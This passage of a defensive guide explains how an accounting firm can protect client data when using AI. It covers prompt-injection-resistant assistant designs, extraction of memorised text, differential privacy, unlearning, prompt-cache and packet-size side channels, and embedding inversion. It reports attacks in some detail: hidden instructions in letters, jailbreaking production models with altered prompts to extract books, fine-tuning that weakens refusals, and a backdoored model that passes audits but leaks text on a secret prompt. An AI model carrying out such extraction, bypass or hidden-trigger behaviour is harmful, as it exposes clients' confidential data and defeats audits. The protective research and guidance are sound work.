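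OpenAI's Lockdown Mode applies the same idea to outgoing data. It restricts the network requests through which ChatGPT could send data to an attacker, using fixed rules that a prompt can't override. Hidden text can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI's security chief says the mode suits people at higher risk, including because of the data they handle, and is not meant for everyone. Accountants could easily be in that higher-risk group.

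The most thorough designs track where each piece of data came from. David C cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. Their system, CaMeL, would handle a request to email a client the deadline in their latest tax letter as follows:

1. One model sees only the accountant's request and writes a short program: find the letter, extract the deadline, email it to the client.
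2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns the deadline.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may receive it.
4. Before sending the email, the software checks those labels against the firm's rules.

Hidden text could make the second model return the wrong date, but it could not add a step to the program. If another client's tax number ended up in the email, the number's label would show that this recipient is not allowed to have it, and the software would block the message.

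With this protection, the first model plans without seeing the letter, so the system struggles with open requests such as "do whatever this letter asks". Someone also has to write and update the rules. If they are too strict, employees will face constant approval requests, which brings back the fatigue problem. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes several simpler architectures for different uses. In one, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions.

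### Redesigning the firm's email assistant

In the original plan, one assistant reads incoming mail, searches all 12,000 files and sends email. The firm can split up this assistant and keep most of its usefulness.

1. **Choose the client first.** Limiting the file search to one client also limits theft, since a hidden instruction can then reach one file at most. Ordinary software should take the client from the case open on the accountant's screen, never from the text of a letter.

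2. **Remove every way out from the assistant that reads documents.** It can search the open file and answer questions, but it has no email tool or web access. The firm's software shows its answers as plain text, without loading images or making links clickable.

3. **Turn letters into checked fields.** A separate model without tools reads each letter and fills in a form with the type of letter, tax year, deadline and amount. The software accepts only real dates, numbers and choices from a fixed list. A free-text field for comments would let hidden instructions through again.

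4. **Draft emails from those fields alone.** The drafting model sees the accountant's request and the checked fields, but not the letter or the assistant's summary of it. Its drafts will be plainer, and the accountant must add anything that the form doesn't cover.

5. **Let ordinary software address the email.** Instead of checking an address that the model supplies, it fills in the one on the client's record, so no model can change it. Attachments can come only from the same client's file. An employee who receives a request to change it should phone the client on a number the firm already has.

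6. **Save approval for unusual cases.** Attachments and any message outside the standard types need an accountant's consent. The approval screen should show the full address and open the actual attachment, since a model's description of either could be wrong.

7. **Log failures and limit repeated attempts.** David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls can be an early warning. If the software blocks two suspicious actions after messages from one sender, it can hold that sender's mail for a person to read. This doesn't stop attackers from changing addresses or practising on their own copy of the same product.

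8. **Test the limits without relying on the model.** The firm can replace each model with a simple script that always tries to send out a fake client's data. Every attempt should fail. This test doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists injections, but the firm must repeat it whenever someone adds a tool or changes a permission.

The redesign also stops the assistant from answering useful questions, such as which clients a new pension rule affects. The firm can build a separate search for those questions. It should use only checked numbers and categories from the client database, and it should not be able to read letters or send anything out.

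Even if all these limits work, someone who has taken over a client's email account will receive whatever the firm sends there. The assistant's emails should therefore leave out tax numbers and income figures and ask the client to log in to the firm's website to read them.

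## Measuring what a model can reveal about its training data

The limits on the assistant protect the files it looks up, but not the 10,000 past cases that will train the firm's classifier. If the classifier's weights store a client's details, someone who can query the model may get them without opening any file. The provider's own model could pose the same risk if the contract doesn't bar the provider from training on the firm's data.

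### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model's weights hold the text it has memorised, and extraction means getting the model to output that text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, stresses that a model can hold memorised text that nobody manages to extract. A failed extraction attempt therefore doesn't show that the text is absent.

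Membership inference tests only whether a given record was in the training data, but even that can be damaging. If the firm trained a model on clients under tax investigation, anyone who could tell that a client's case was in the training data would learn of the investigation.

Most membership tests rely on models predicting their training text better than other text. The original method was to train imitation models with and without a record and compare their outputs, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025). The signal is weaker in large language models because developers train them on more data and pass over it fewer times. Another reason, according to *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026), is that text inside and outside these huge training sets often looks alike.

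A model can leak sensitive data even when attacks on it perform poorly on average. In *Leak It* (2026), no attack based on sampling a model's outputs was significantly better at identifying training documents than a method that ignored the model. Yet some documents leaked identifiers of the kind found in client files. An auditor who reports only the average could therefore miss that a model outputs a client's tax number.

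### The standard extraction test and its missing baseline

In the standard test, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, or about 37 words. The tester usually has the model choose the most likely token at each step, so each passage gets one attempt.

Testing only whether a model's likeliest continuation matches the source exactly can miss text that the model would often produce in normal use. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. One Llama model's likeliest continuation differed slightly from the book, so the test missed the passage. With ordinary random sampling, the model would produce the exact text about one time in seven, and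 something almost identical at least 36% of the time.

The test can also wrongly count a sentence as memorized, because a capable model may produce a likely sentence that it has never seen. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used a published method that searches for a short prompt to draw out a chosen quotation. It worked on a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a sentence that a basketball player said in 2026, years after the model's training ended.

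One proposal is to run every extraction test on comparable text that the model can't have seen, and use the result as a baseline. This was done for the open model OLMo 2 32B by comparing 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff with 5,000 from entries dated 2024.

| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced exactly | Baseline from unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
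| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Ordinary predictability could therefore explain about a quarter of the 10-token rate, but it explains almost none of the 50-token rate. The 0.04% came from a single match, and the model had probably seen that text after all.

The same comparison works for a single passage if the tester can calculate how likely the model is to produce it. With *N* unseen passages, the tester computes

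(1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

A passage that outscores all 5,000 comparison passages gets a p-value of 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. An unseen passage drawn in the same way would score that high at most 0.02% of the time, so memorisation is the better explanation.

A passage can be hard to extract even when there is strong evidence that the model has memorised it. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a recent novel by the same author as the baseline. Only 12.3% of the book had at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 attempts. They would reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes both tests. Limiting the number of questions each user can ask is therefore a useful defence, though it won't stop someone who has stolen the weights.

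A tax number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so the firm can't rely on length to rule out a coincidental match. It needs its own baseline, such as invented numbers in the same format that it kept out of training. A baseline matters even more for email addresses, since a model can often guess an address from a name and a company.

### Books from deployed models

Providers train their models to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, and many also filter outputs. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested these protections on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If it refused, they tried up to 10,000 versions of the instruction with altered spelling, capitals or word order. Once a model complied, they repeatedly asked it to continue. They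 counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words as extracted text.

The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of book extracted | Longest passage | Altered instructions needed | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | None | $2.44 |
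| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a safety ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its result may reflect its refusals more than what its weights hold. The models produced 10% or less of most other books, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly the full text of four of the 13 they tried. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models' training cutoffs, and every model failed at the first step.

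All four models are now old, and newer ones may resist this procedure. A famous novel is also very different from a client's letter, because the web has many copies and quotations of the novel. The experiment shows that memorised text can be extracted despite refusals and filters, but the firm can't infer from it how often a model would reproduce a letter that appeared only once in its training data.

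### Text that fine-tuning brings back

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples look harmless. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced long passages by unrelated authors, including unbroken runs of more than 460 words.

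Cooper disputes the paper's headline figure, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. The measure counts any match of five words and pools the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts were detailed summaries, so a model could sometimes rebuild a phrase from words in the prompt. Liu and colleagues also didn't run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories instead of real novels, it still "covered" 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*.

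A revised version of the paper compares each book with text that the models wrote for other books. This gives a chance score of 11.1%, well below the average of 48.5% in the tests on unrelated authors. But the prompts in that comparison summarised the other books, so it can't show how many matches came from words in the prompt. The revised version also reports that runs of more than 50 words made up only 5.6% of the covered text. The share varied greatly, and for GPT-4o such runs covered 68.9% of *Coraline*.

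The headline therefore probably overstates how much of a typical book the models had memorised. But Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine, and they show that a model can hold text it appears not to reveal. A provider's evidence that its chatbot refuses to recite training data doesn't show what a customer could extract by fine-tuning. For the same reason, the firm should restrict who can fine-tune its classifier, as well as who can query it.

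### How often a detail must appear

Books are a poor guide to client data, so experiments with planted personal details are more useful. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion weights on 75,000 examples of ordinary tasks. They mixed in 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each in a short text that appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They then gave each model the words before the address or number and checked whether the response contained the missing detail.

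The table shows the share of details they extracted after ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

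The extraction rate first passed 50% at 10 copies for two models and at 50 copies for the third, but never passed it for VaultGemma. Each number of copies was tested with different details, so the researchers repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B using the same 50 details throughout. The rate rose from 0% at one copy to 90% at 10 and 98% at 50, which confirms that repetition itself caused the increase.

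These thresholds depend heavily on how the models are trained. In a second set of experiments, Noor and colleagues chose the training settings that gave each model its best results on the ordinary tasks. With these settings, Gemma-3-1B leaked about 30% of the details that appeared only once, though this varied widely between runs. VaultGemma leaked 96% of those that appeared 10 times. A firm that tunes its classifier for accuracy may therefore increase what it leaks without noticing.

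The experiment also differs from the firm's situation. The repeated texts were exact copies, whereas a client's tax number would appear in many different letters. And the models were small, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

Membership tests were a poor substitute for trying to extract the details. In the second set of experiments, one test ranked a training example above an unseen one more than 96% of the time for three of the four models. In the main experiments, the same kind of score ranked an extractable detail above a safe one only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

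A dishonest trainer can exploit this gap. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) built a model that passed the usual audits but output its planted text word for word when given one secret prompt.

### How differentially private training works

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model. Let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ by one record, and let *M* be the training program, which makes some random choices. The program is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

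P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* · P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

A smaller *ε* (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and *δ* (delta) is a small extra allowance. If both were zero, including a client's record would not change the chance of any outcome. At *ε* = 5, e^*ε* is about 148, so an outcome with a 0.1% chance without the record could have a chance of up to about 14.8%, plus *δ*, with it.

Developers usually achieve this with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which changes ordinary training as follows:

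1. The program picks a random batch of examples.
2. For each example separately, it computes the gradient *g*, a list of numbers showing how the error on that example depends on each weight.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length *C* by multiplying it by min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖), where ‖*g*‖ is the gradient's length.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σC*, where a larger *σ* gives more privacy.
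5. It divides the result by the batch size and uses it to adjust the weights.
6. It repeats these steps while a separate calculation adds up the privacy loss, which must stay within the chosen *ε* and *δ*.

Clipping limits how far one unusual case can push the weights, and the noise hides what remains of its influence.

Noor and colleagues tested clipping alone as well as the full method. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, clipping cut the extraction rate for details that appeared 10 times from 64.4% to 2.2%, but they could still extract every detail that appeared 50 times. For Gemma-3-1B, clipping raised the rate for details that appeared 50 times from 61.7% to 83.3%. Clipping usually had little effect on accuracy and sometimes improved it.

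All 9,600 attempts to extract details from models trained with full DP-SGD at *ε* = 5 and *δ* = 0.00001 failed. Ten random attempts at each detail also failed. But the 9,600 attempts reused the same 800 details across models and training runs, and only 80 of those details appeared 50 times, so by the 3/*n* rule the extraction rate for details repeated that often could still be almost 4%.

DP-SGD reduced accuracy. The table compares it with ordinary training on two tasks: sorting news stories by topic and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

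| Model | News topics, ordinary | News topics, DP-SGD | Sentence pairs, ordinary | Sentence pairs, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The second task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma did no better than guessing. Better training settings reduced the loss of accuracy in the second set of experiments, where DP-SGD at the same *ε* lowered accuracy on news topics by 5 to 14 percentage points. The researchers still extracted nothing. Sorting news is closer to what the firm's classifier does, but the firm has far fewer examples, so each one would be used in a larger share of the training steps and need more noise to hide it.

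A provider can also apply the method from the start of pretraining, as Google did with VaultGemma. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), a test of about a million training samples found no memorised text, but the model was only about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma's texts on AI topics were 43.2% factually accurate on average, against 51.9% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. The guarantee covers only the pretraining data, so Noor and colleagues could extract details they had added through ordinary fine-tuning.

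### One record or one person

The formula protects one record, but a client may appear in many. The standard way to extend the guarantee to *k* records replaces *ε* with *kε* and *δ* with

*δ* (1 + e^*ε* + e^(2*ε*) + … + e^((*k*−1)*ε*))

The effect is easiest to see with a secret number. Che and colleagues show how differential privacy limits extraction in terms of how easily an attacker could guess the secret without the model. A simple form of the limit is e^*ε* times the chance of guessing, plus *δ*. Suppose the secret is a random seven-digit number and the attacker gets one guess, so the chance is one in 10 million. The settings that Noor and colleagues used then give these limits:

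| Records containing the number | Highest chance of extraction that the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025% |
| 2 | 0.37% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 4 or more | No useful limit |

At 50 records, *kε* is 250 and the permitted probability ratio is about 10¹⁰⁸. Che and colleagues prove that the standard conversion overstates how much protection is lost when records are repeated. A more exact calculation would therefore improve some of these figures, though it is unlikely to help much at 50 records.

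Noor and colleagues nevertheless extracted nothing at 50 copies. They tried particular attacks on four models, whereas a proof has to account for the best possible attack. The experiment is somewhat reassuring, but the firm shouldn't tell a client with 50 letters in the training set that *ε* = 5 guarantees their privacy.

Even for a single record, the guarantee does little to protect facts that are easy to guess. If half of the firm's clients have an overseas account, an attacker has a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether a particular client has one. At *ε* = 5, the guarantee would allow the model to raise that chance to 99.7%.

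A better approach is to protect all of a person's records together. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) evaluates two ways to do this. One adds enough noise to make the *k*-record guarantee meaningful, and the other clips each person's combined contribution instead of each example. The firm should therefore ask anyone offering a differentially private model what counts as one record. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its guarantee treats repeats of the same sequence as separate units, although some documents could appear up to seven times.

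Protecting a client's entire file doesn't protect information about that client in other files. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) points out that removing one person's data often doesn't remove the private information about them. For example, a client's income might also appear in a spouse's tax return or a business partner's letters.

### Removing a record after training

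Suppose a client leaves the firm and asks it to delete their data. Retraining the classifier without their cases takes time and money. Machine unlearning is meant to avoid retraining by adjusting the existing weights until the model no longer produces the unwanted information.

Information that a model has unlearned often comes back when the model is quantized. Many companies run models in this compressed form, which rounds each weight to one of a few values, such as 16 values at 4 bits per weight. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), models that had unlearned a set of news articles kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge of them. After 4-bit quantization, this rose to about 54%.

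*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) explains that unlearning may change each weight by only about a millionth, while the steps in 4-bit rounding are hundreds of times larger. Most weights therefore round to the same value as before. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, and none combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits did no harm.

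Newer methods do better on this problem. After 4-bit rounding, the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept the score for word-for-word memorisation below 6 out of 100 on news articles and below 1 on books. But the score for knowledge of the news articles' content rose from about 19 to 29. A client who asks for deletion presumably wants the firm to remove the facts as well as the wording.

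Rounding is only one way to recover the information. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies in which models leaked supposedly forgotten material when someone rephrased the question or asked it in another language. Che and colleagues cite other studies in which light fine-tuning on loosely related public text brought back whole passages. A provider that offers unlearning should use all of these attacks to test the compressed version of the model that it runs.

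The firm should plan to retrain instead. With the partition-and-vote design, it only has to retrain the models that learned from the departed client's cases. It must also deal with the earlier classifier it kept as a backup, which learned from those cases too.

### Preparing the past cases

The firm can reduce most of these risks before training starts. A classifier rarely needs a client's name, email address or tax number to choose a category, and nobody can extract a detail that was never in the training data. The firm should remove such details, then count how often any that remain appear across the whole set. Ten years of letters could easily repeat a client's details 10 times, and two of the four models revealed most of the details that appeared that often in their training data.

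The firm can then run its own version of the experiment by Noor and colleagues. Before training a trial classifier, it adds invented client details to the cases, some once and others 5, 10 or 50 times, and holds back a similar set as a baseline. If a tester can extract planted details that appear as often as some real clients' details do, the firm should remove more data, train for fewer passes or use DP-SGD. It should train the final classifier on the cases without the planted details, using the same settings as the trial.

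The software around the classifier can also discard any output that isn't the name of a valid category. An employee, or an outsider with a stolen password, then can't make the classifier print a past case. They could still try membership inference from the categories, although hiding the model's confidence scores makes this harder. These measures don't stop someone who has copied the weights, so the firm should guard the weights as carefully as the case files.

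## Keeping requests separate from other users and eavesdroppers

A provider can still leak information about the firm's letters even if it never trains on those letters and encrypts every connection. Other customers may be able to tell what the firm sent from how quickly the service responds, and an eavesdropper may be able to guess the subject from the size of the encrypted packets. Security researchers call such leaks side channels.

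### How a shared cache reveals a prompt

A model's calculations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts with the same opening produce the same intermediate results up to the first difference. A provider can cache these results and reuse them when the opening appears again. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, found that caching cut the time to the first token of the response from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion weights and an opening of 2,119 tokens.

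If customers share a cache, one of them can guess how another's prompt begins, send that text and time the response. A fast response suggests that someone recently sent a prompt with that opening. The attacker may not need to measure time, because some services report how much of a prompt came from the cache. OpenRouter's *prompt caching* guide lists a "cached_tokens" field in the usage data returned with each response.

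Suppose many accounting firms use the same software, which starts every prompt with the same long instructions, followed by the client's tax number. Someone who knows the template could fill in a number and learn whether any firm sharing the cache had recently asked about that client. Addagada points out that checking one value takes a single request, even if reconstructing the whole prompt would be hard. The attacker can't tell from the response which firm asked, but may be able to guess if only a few firms share the cache.

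Reading text that the attacker can't guess is much harder. Sun, Cai and colleagues (*KeyPooling*, 2026) recovered eight consecutive words that they had planted through a second account on a commercial service. They had only four candidates for each word, and the experiment took 258 requests, including controls. They estimate that the same procedure would take 98,370 requests with a dictionary of 2,048 words. Two attempts with eight candidates per word stopped early because some responses didn't come from the cache as expected. They found no commercial service from which they could reliably extract arbitrary text.

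Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the time difference was easier to see with longer openings and larger models. It nearly disappeared on busy servers, where requests spent more time in the queue than the cache saved.

### What CacheProbe found

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) detected caches shared among all users at seven providers, including OpenAI, in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. Most providers have since separated caches by account or organisation, according to Fahey (2026), who tested in *CacheProbe* whether a gateway could undo that separation. OpenRouter, a popular commercial gateway, normally uses its own account to send customers' requests to a provider, so the requests all appear to come from one customer.

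The tests ran from 12 November to 8 December 2025 and covered one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. Fahey reached each model directly, through OpenRouter's account, and through OpenRouter with the customer's own provider key. For each route, the simulated victim and attacker used either the same account or different ones, which gave six configurations per provider.

Each configuration had 250 pairs of measurements. One request in each pair used a new random prompt, to measure the normal response time. For the other, the victim sent a random prompt of 4,096 tokens, and the attacker then sent one with the same first 3,891 tokens. Fahey compared the response times and checked any reported counts of cached tokens. When the victim and attacker used the same account, every provider showed caching on every route. The table shows the results for different accounts.

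| Provider | Direct | Through OpenRouter's account | Through OpenRouter with own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | 100% cache hits | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | 4.8% cache hits | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Different response times (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | No sharing detected |

OpenAI's 4.8% is well below the 50% that Fahey's rule required for a detection, but even a few hits are evidence of sharing because two random prompts would practically never match by chance. The direct result for Groq is slightly less clear than the table suggests. Its response times differed with a p-value of 0.0083, which is far from Fahey's threshold of 10⁻⁸, and no response reported cached tokens.

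Fahey told OpenRouter about the problem in November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but didn't respond to the invitation to view it.

Sharing between accounts was still present the following summer. Sun and colleagues selected 28 of the most used closed models on OpenRouter, based on rankings from late July and early August 2026. They found sharing for 12 models. For one other, they found none on the route they tested. Tests of 11 were inconclusive, and they didn't test the remaining four. On one route, they detected sharing in all five trials through OpenRouter's account and in none of the five trials with customers' own keys.

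Other gateways can cause the same problem. Sun and colleagues tested five open-source ones, including LiteLLM, and none gave each customer a separate provider key by default. When two customers shared a key, all five gateways exposed one customer's cached prompts to the other, whether the provider was OpenAI or Anthropic.

If the accounting firm runs LiteLLM just for itself, only its staff share the cache. Sharing could still matter if one team must not know whom another is advising, and would matter more if the firm opened its assistant to clients. OpenAI separates caches only by organisation. Anthropic separates them by workspace on its own API, but allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation, so the firm couldn't give each of its 12,000 clients its own workspace.

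### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to give each customer a separate cache. A server can do this by mixing a secret value for each customer, called a salt, into the labels it uses to find cached text. Identical openings from two customers then get different labels and never match. But the server must process common openings again for every customer. In tests reported in *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026), this made the median wait for the first token 44% to 46% longer on a model with 14 billion weights.

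Sharing only the public part of a prompt would avoid most of this loss. Addagada estimates that salting from the point where prompts begin to differ would keep about 93% of the time saved if 2,000 of 2,119 tokens were shared. Sun and colleagues modelled the cost of processing ordinary chatbot conversations, each placed after the long public instructions of an AI agent. Complete separation cost 2.3 to 3.1 times as much as full sharing, while sharing only approved public instructions added 1.7% to 2.5% to the cost of full sharing. However, this approach depends on someone correctly deciding which text is public.

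Selective isolation lets customers share a cache but restricts sharing when activity looks suspicious. CacheSolidarity flags the opening of a prompt once a second customer reuses it, then limits further reuse. It achieved up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower delays than separate caches.

Mirage disguises the timing of responses. It counts how many different continuations a user tries after a sensitive opening, and delays the responses once there are too many. In one test the median wait rose from 150 to 418 milliseconds during an attack, while ordinary public requests were at most 1.5% slower than on an unprotected server. Mirage cut the success rate of three published attacks from as high as 92% to at most 0.4%. By default it doesn't delay the first guess, which may be acceptable against someone reconstructing a long secret, but not against someone checking a tax number, who needs only one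 guess.

In November 2026, two of the KeyPooling researchers identified a more general problem with sharing a cache and hiding its effects. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) traces what happens to the time saved by a cache hit. Servers process queued requests in steps, each with a limited number of tokens. If the cache already holds part of a prompt, the server has room for more work in that step, and every request queued behind that prompt can finish earlier.

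An attacker can therefore send unrelated short requests before and after a guess and watch when those requests finish. Delaying the response to the guess doesn't prevent this. On an otherwise idle server, a hit of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

Sun and Xiao scored the attack by the chance that it answered "cached" when the text was in the cache, minus the chance that it gave that answer when the text wasn't. A perfect attack scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. A single guess scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more, with recorded real traffic on one server at up to half its capacity. The attack scored about 0.98 against CacheSolidarity. Random delays reduced the score to 0.1 only when they averaged 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, depending on the length of the text.

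They didn't test Mirage, but it keeps the server running at full speed while it holds back a response, so requests behind the guess should still finish early. They also didn't test any commercial service. Their attack works less well when a provider spreads requests over several servers without regard to what each has cached.

Sun and Xiao's proof explains why better disguises can't solve the problem completely. If a customer's requests run faster because of text that others sent, the customer can observe the speedup and learn something about that text. If nothing leaks, only the provider can benefit from sharing a cache. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate cache for each group of users who trust one another.

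The firm should insist on having its own cache. It loses little speed because its standing instructions can still be reused for all its letters.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides the words in a response but not the size of the packets or when they arrive. Many services stream a response, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Longer tokens make larger packets, so an observer sees a pattern of sizes and pauses that depends on the text.

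Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft showed in *Whisper Leak* (November 2025) that patterns in encrypted traffic can reveal a conversation's topic. They recorded traffic from 28 models and trained classifiers to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from unrelated questions. For many models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a standard measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that were on the target topic) with recall (the share of conversations on that topic that were flagged).

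That score doesn't show how the attack would perform when the target topic is rare, so the researchers also estimated results for one target conversation among 10,000 others. For many models, the classifier could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm. An attacker could use this to pick out people for further investigation, but would miss most conversations on the topic.

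The attacker must be able to watch the connection, as an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network might. They also need examples of the target model's traffic about the topic. The attack identifies topics chosen in advance and doesn't recover the client's name or income. But for an accounting firm, the fact that someone is asking about a tax investigation could itself be confidential.

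OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to the streamed data, which makes packet sizes less informative. Mistral made a similar change, and xAI also introduced protection. Microsoft considered the attack no longer a practical risk to its Azure service. The researchers tested random padding, sending tokens in groups and inserting extra packets. Each defence made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

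Padding also leaves the timing of a response visible. Sun and Xiao list further attacks that use the timing of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. Easily predicted text arrives in larger groups, so the timing can still reveal information about the text. The firm can avoid most of this leakage by turning off streaming for letter summaries. An observer would then see only the total size and the overall delay, but the accountant would wait a little longer for the first words.

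### Why vectors need the same protection as documents

The firm's file search compares lists of numbers called vectors, or embeddings. A vector that captures a passage's meaning well enough for a search can also help someone reconstruct the passage. A supplier may still describe an index of vectors as anonymous, because the numbers look meaningless to a person.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to reconstruct text from a stolen vector. The model repeatedly guesses the text, converts the guess into a vector, compares that with the stolen one, and revises the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly and 89% of patients' full names in short clinical notes. Exact recovery was much less common for longer passages, but an attacker may need only the name and diagnosis.

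The method requires access to the embedding model that made the vectors, but keeping that model secret is a weaker defence than this requirement suggests. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated vectors from an unknown model into those of a known one without any matching pairs of text. Someone who had stolen only the index could then infer sensitive facts about the documents, though not reconstruct them exactly.

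The firm should therefore give the index the same access limits, encryption and deletion rules as the client files. When it deletes a letter, it must also delete the letter's vectors, including any in backups. Many indexes store the original passages beside the vectors, so a thief could read them without having to reconstruct the text.

### Checks to run or request

The firm can check for a shared cache by running a four-request test from Sun and colleagues with two accounts at the same gateway. The test should use long random text with no client data, and the same model and route throughout.

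| Request | Cached tokens if accounts share a cache | Cached tokens if no sharing is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Account A sends a new text | 0 | 0 |
| Account B sends the same text | More than 0 | 0 |
| Account A sends it again | More than 0 | More than 0 |
| Account B sends an unrelated text | 0 | 0 |

If the third request shows no cached tokens, caching didn't work and the test is inconclusive. A few trials that show no sharing aren't enough either, because at the 4.8% rate Fahey measured for OpenAI, five independent trials would all miss it 78% of the time. The firm would need 61 trials, each with new text, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

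To check for packet padding, a network administrator can have the model repeat the same harmless sentence several times with streaming on, and record the packet sizes. If the sizes follow the same pattern each time, the provider probably isn't adding random padding. Varying sizes are weaker evidence of padding, because the service may be grouping the tokens differently each time.

Some answers have to come from the suppliers:

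- Which customers, teams or users can share a cache? The answer should name the exact boundary, such as an organisation or workspace, and cover any cloud platform through which the firm buys the model.
- Does the gateway use our provider account or its own? Using the firm's own keys helps only if they belong to an account that the provider keeps separate. Two keys in one OpenAI organisation still share a cache.
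- Does the separation survive retries, backup routes and any second gateway? Sun and colleagues found that a second gateway could replace the customer's identity and undo the separation.
- How do you hide packet sizes in streamed responses, and who has tested the protection?
- Who can read or export our vectors, and how soon do they disappear from the index and its backups after we delete a document?

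## Deciding which client data may be sent at all

A separate cache keeps other customers from learning about a letter, but it doesn't give the firm permission to send the letter. That depends on what the letter contains, who supplied it and what the firm owes them. The firm can take the same five steps for every kind of data:

1. Identify the data. This means the whole prompt, including anything the software added from a client's file.
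2. Find the duty. It may come from a law, a professional rule, a contract or a court order, and the firm has to satisfy every one that applies.
3. Get the permission. Sometimes the law already gives it, and sometimes the firm must ask the client, the client's lawyer or a court.
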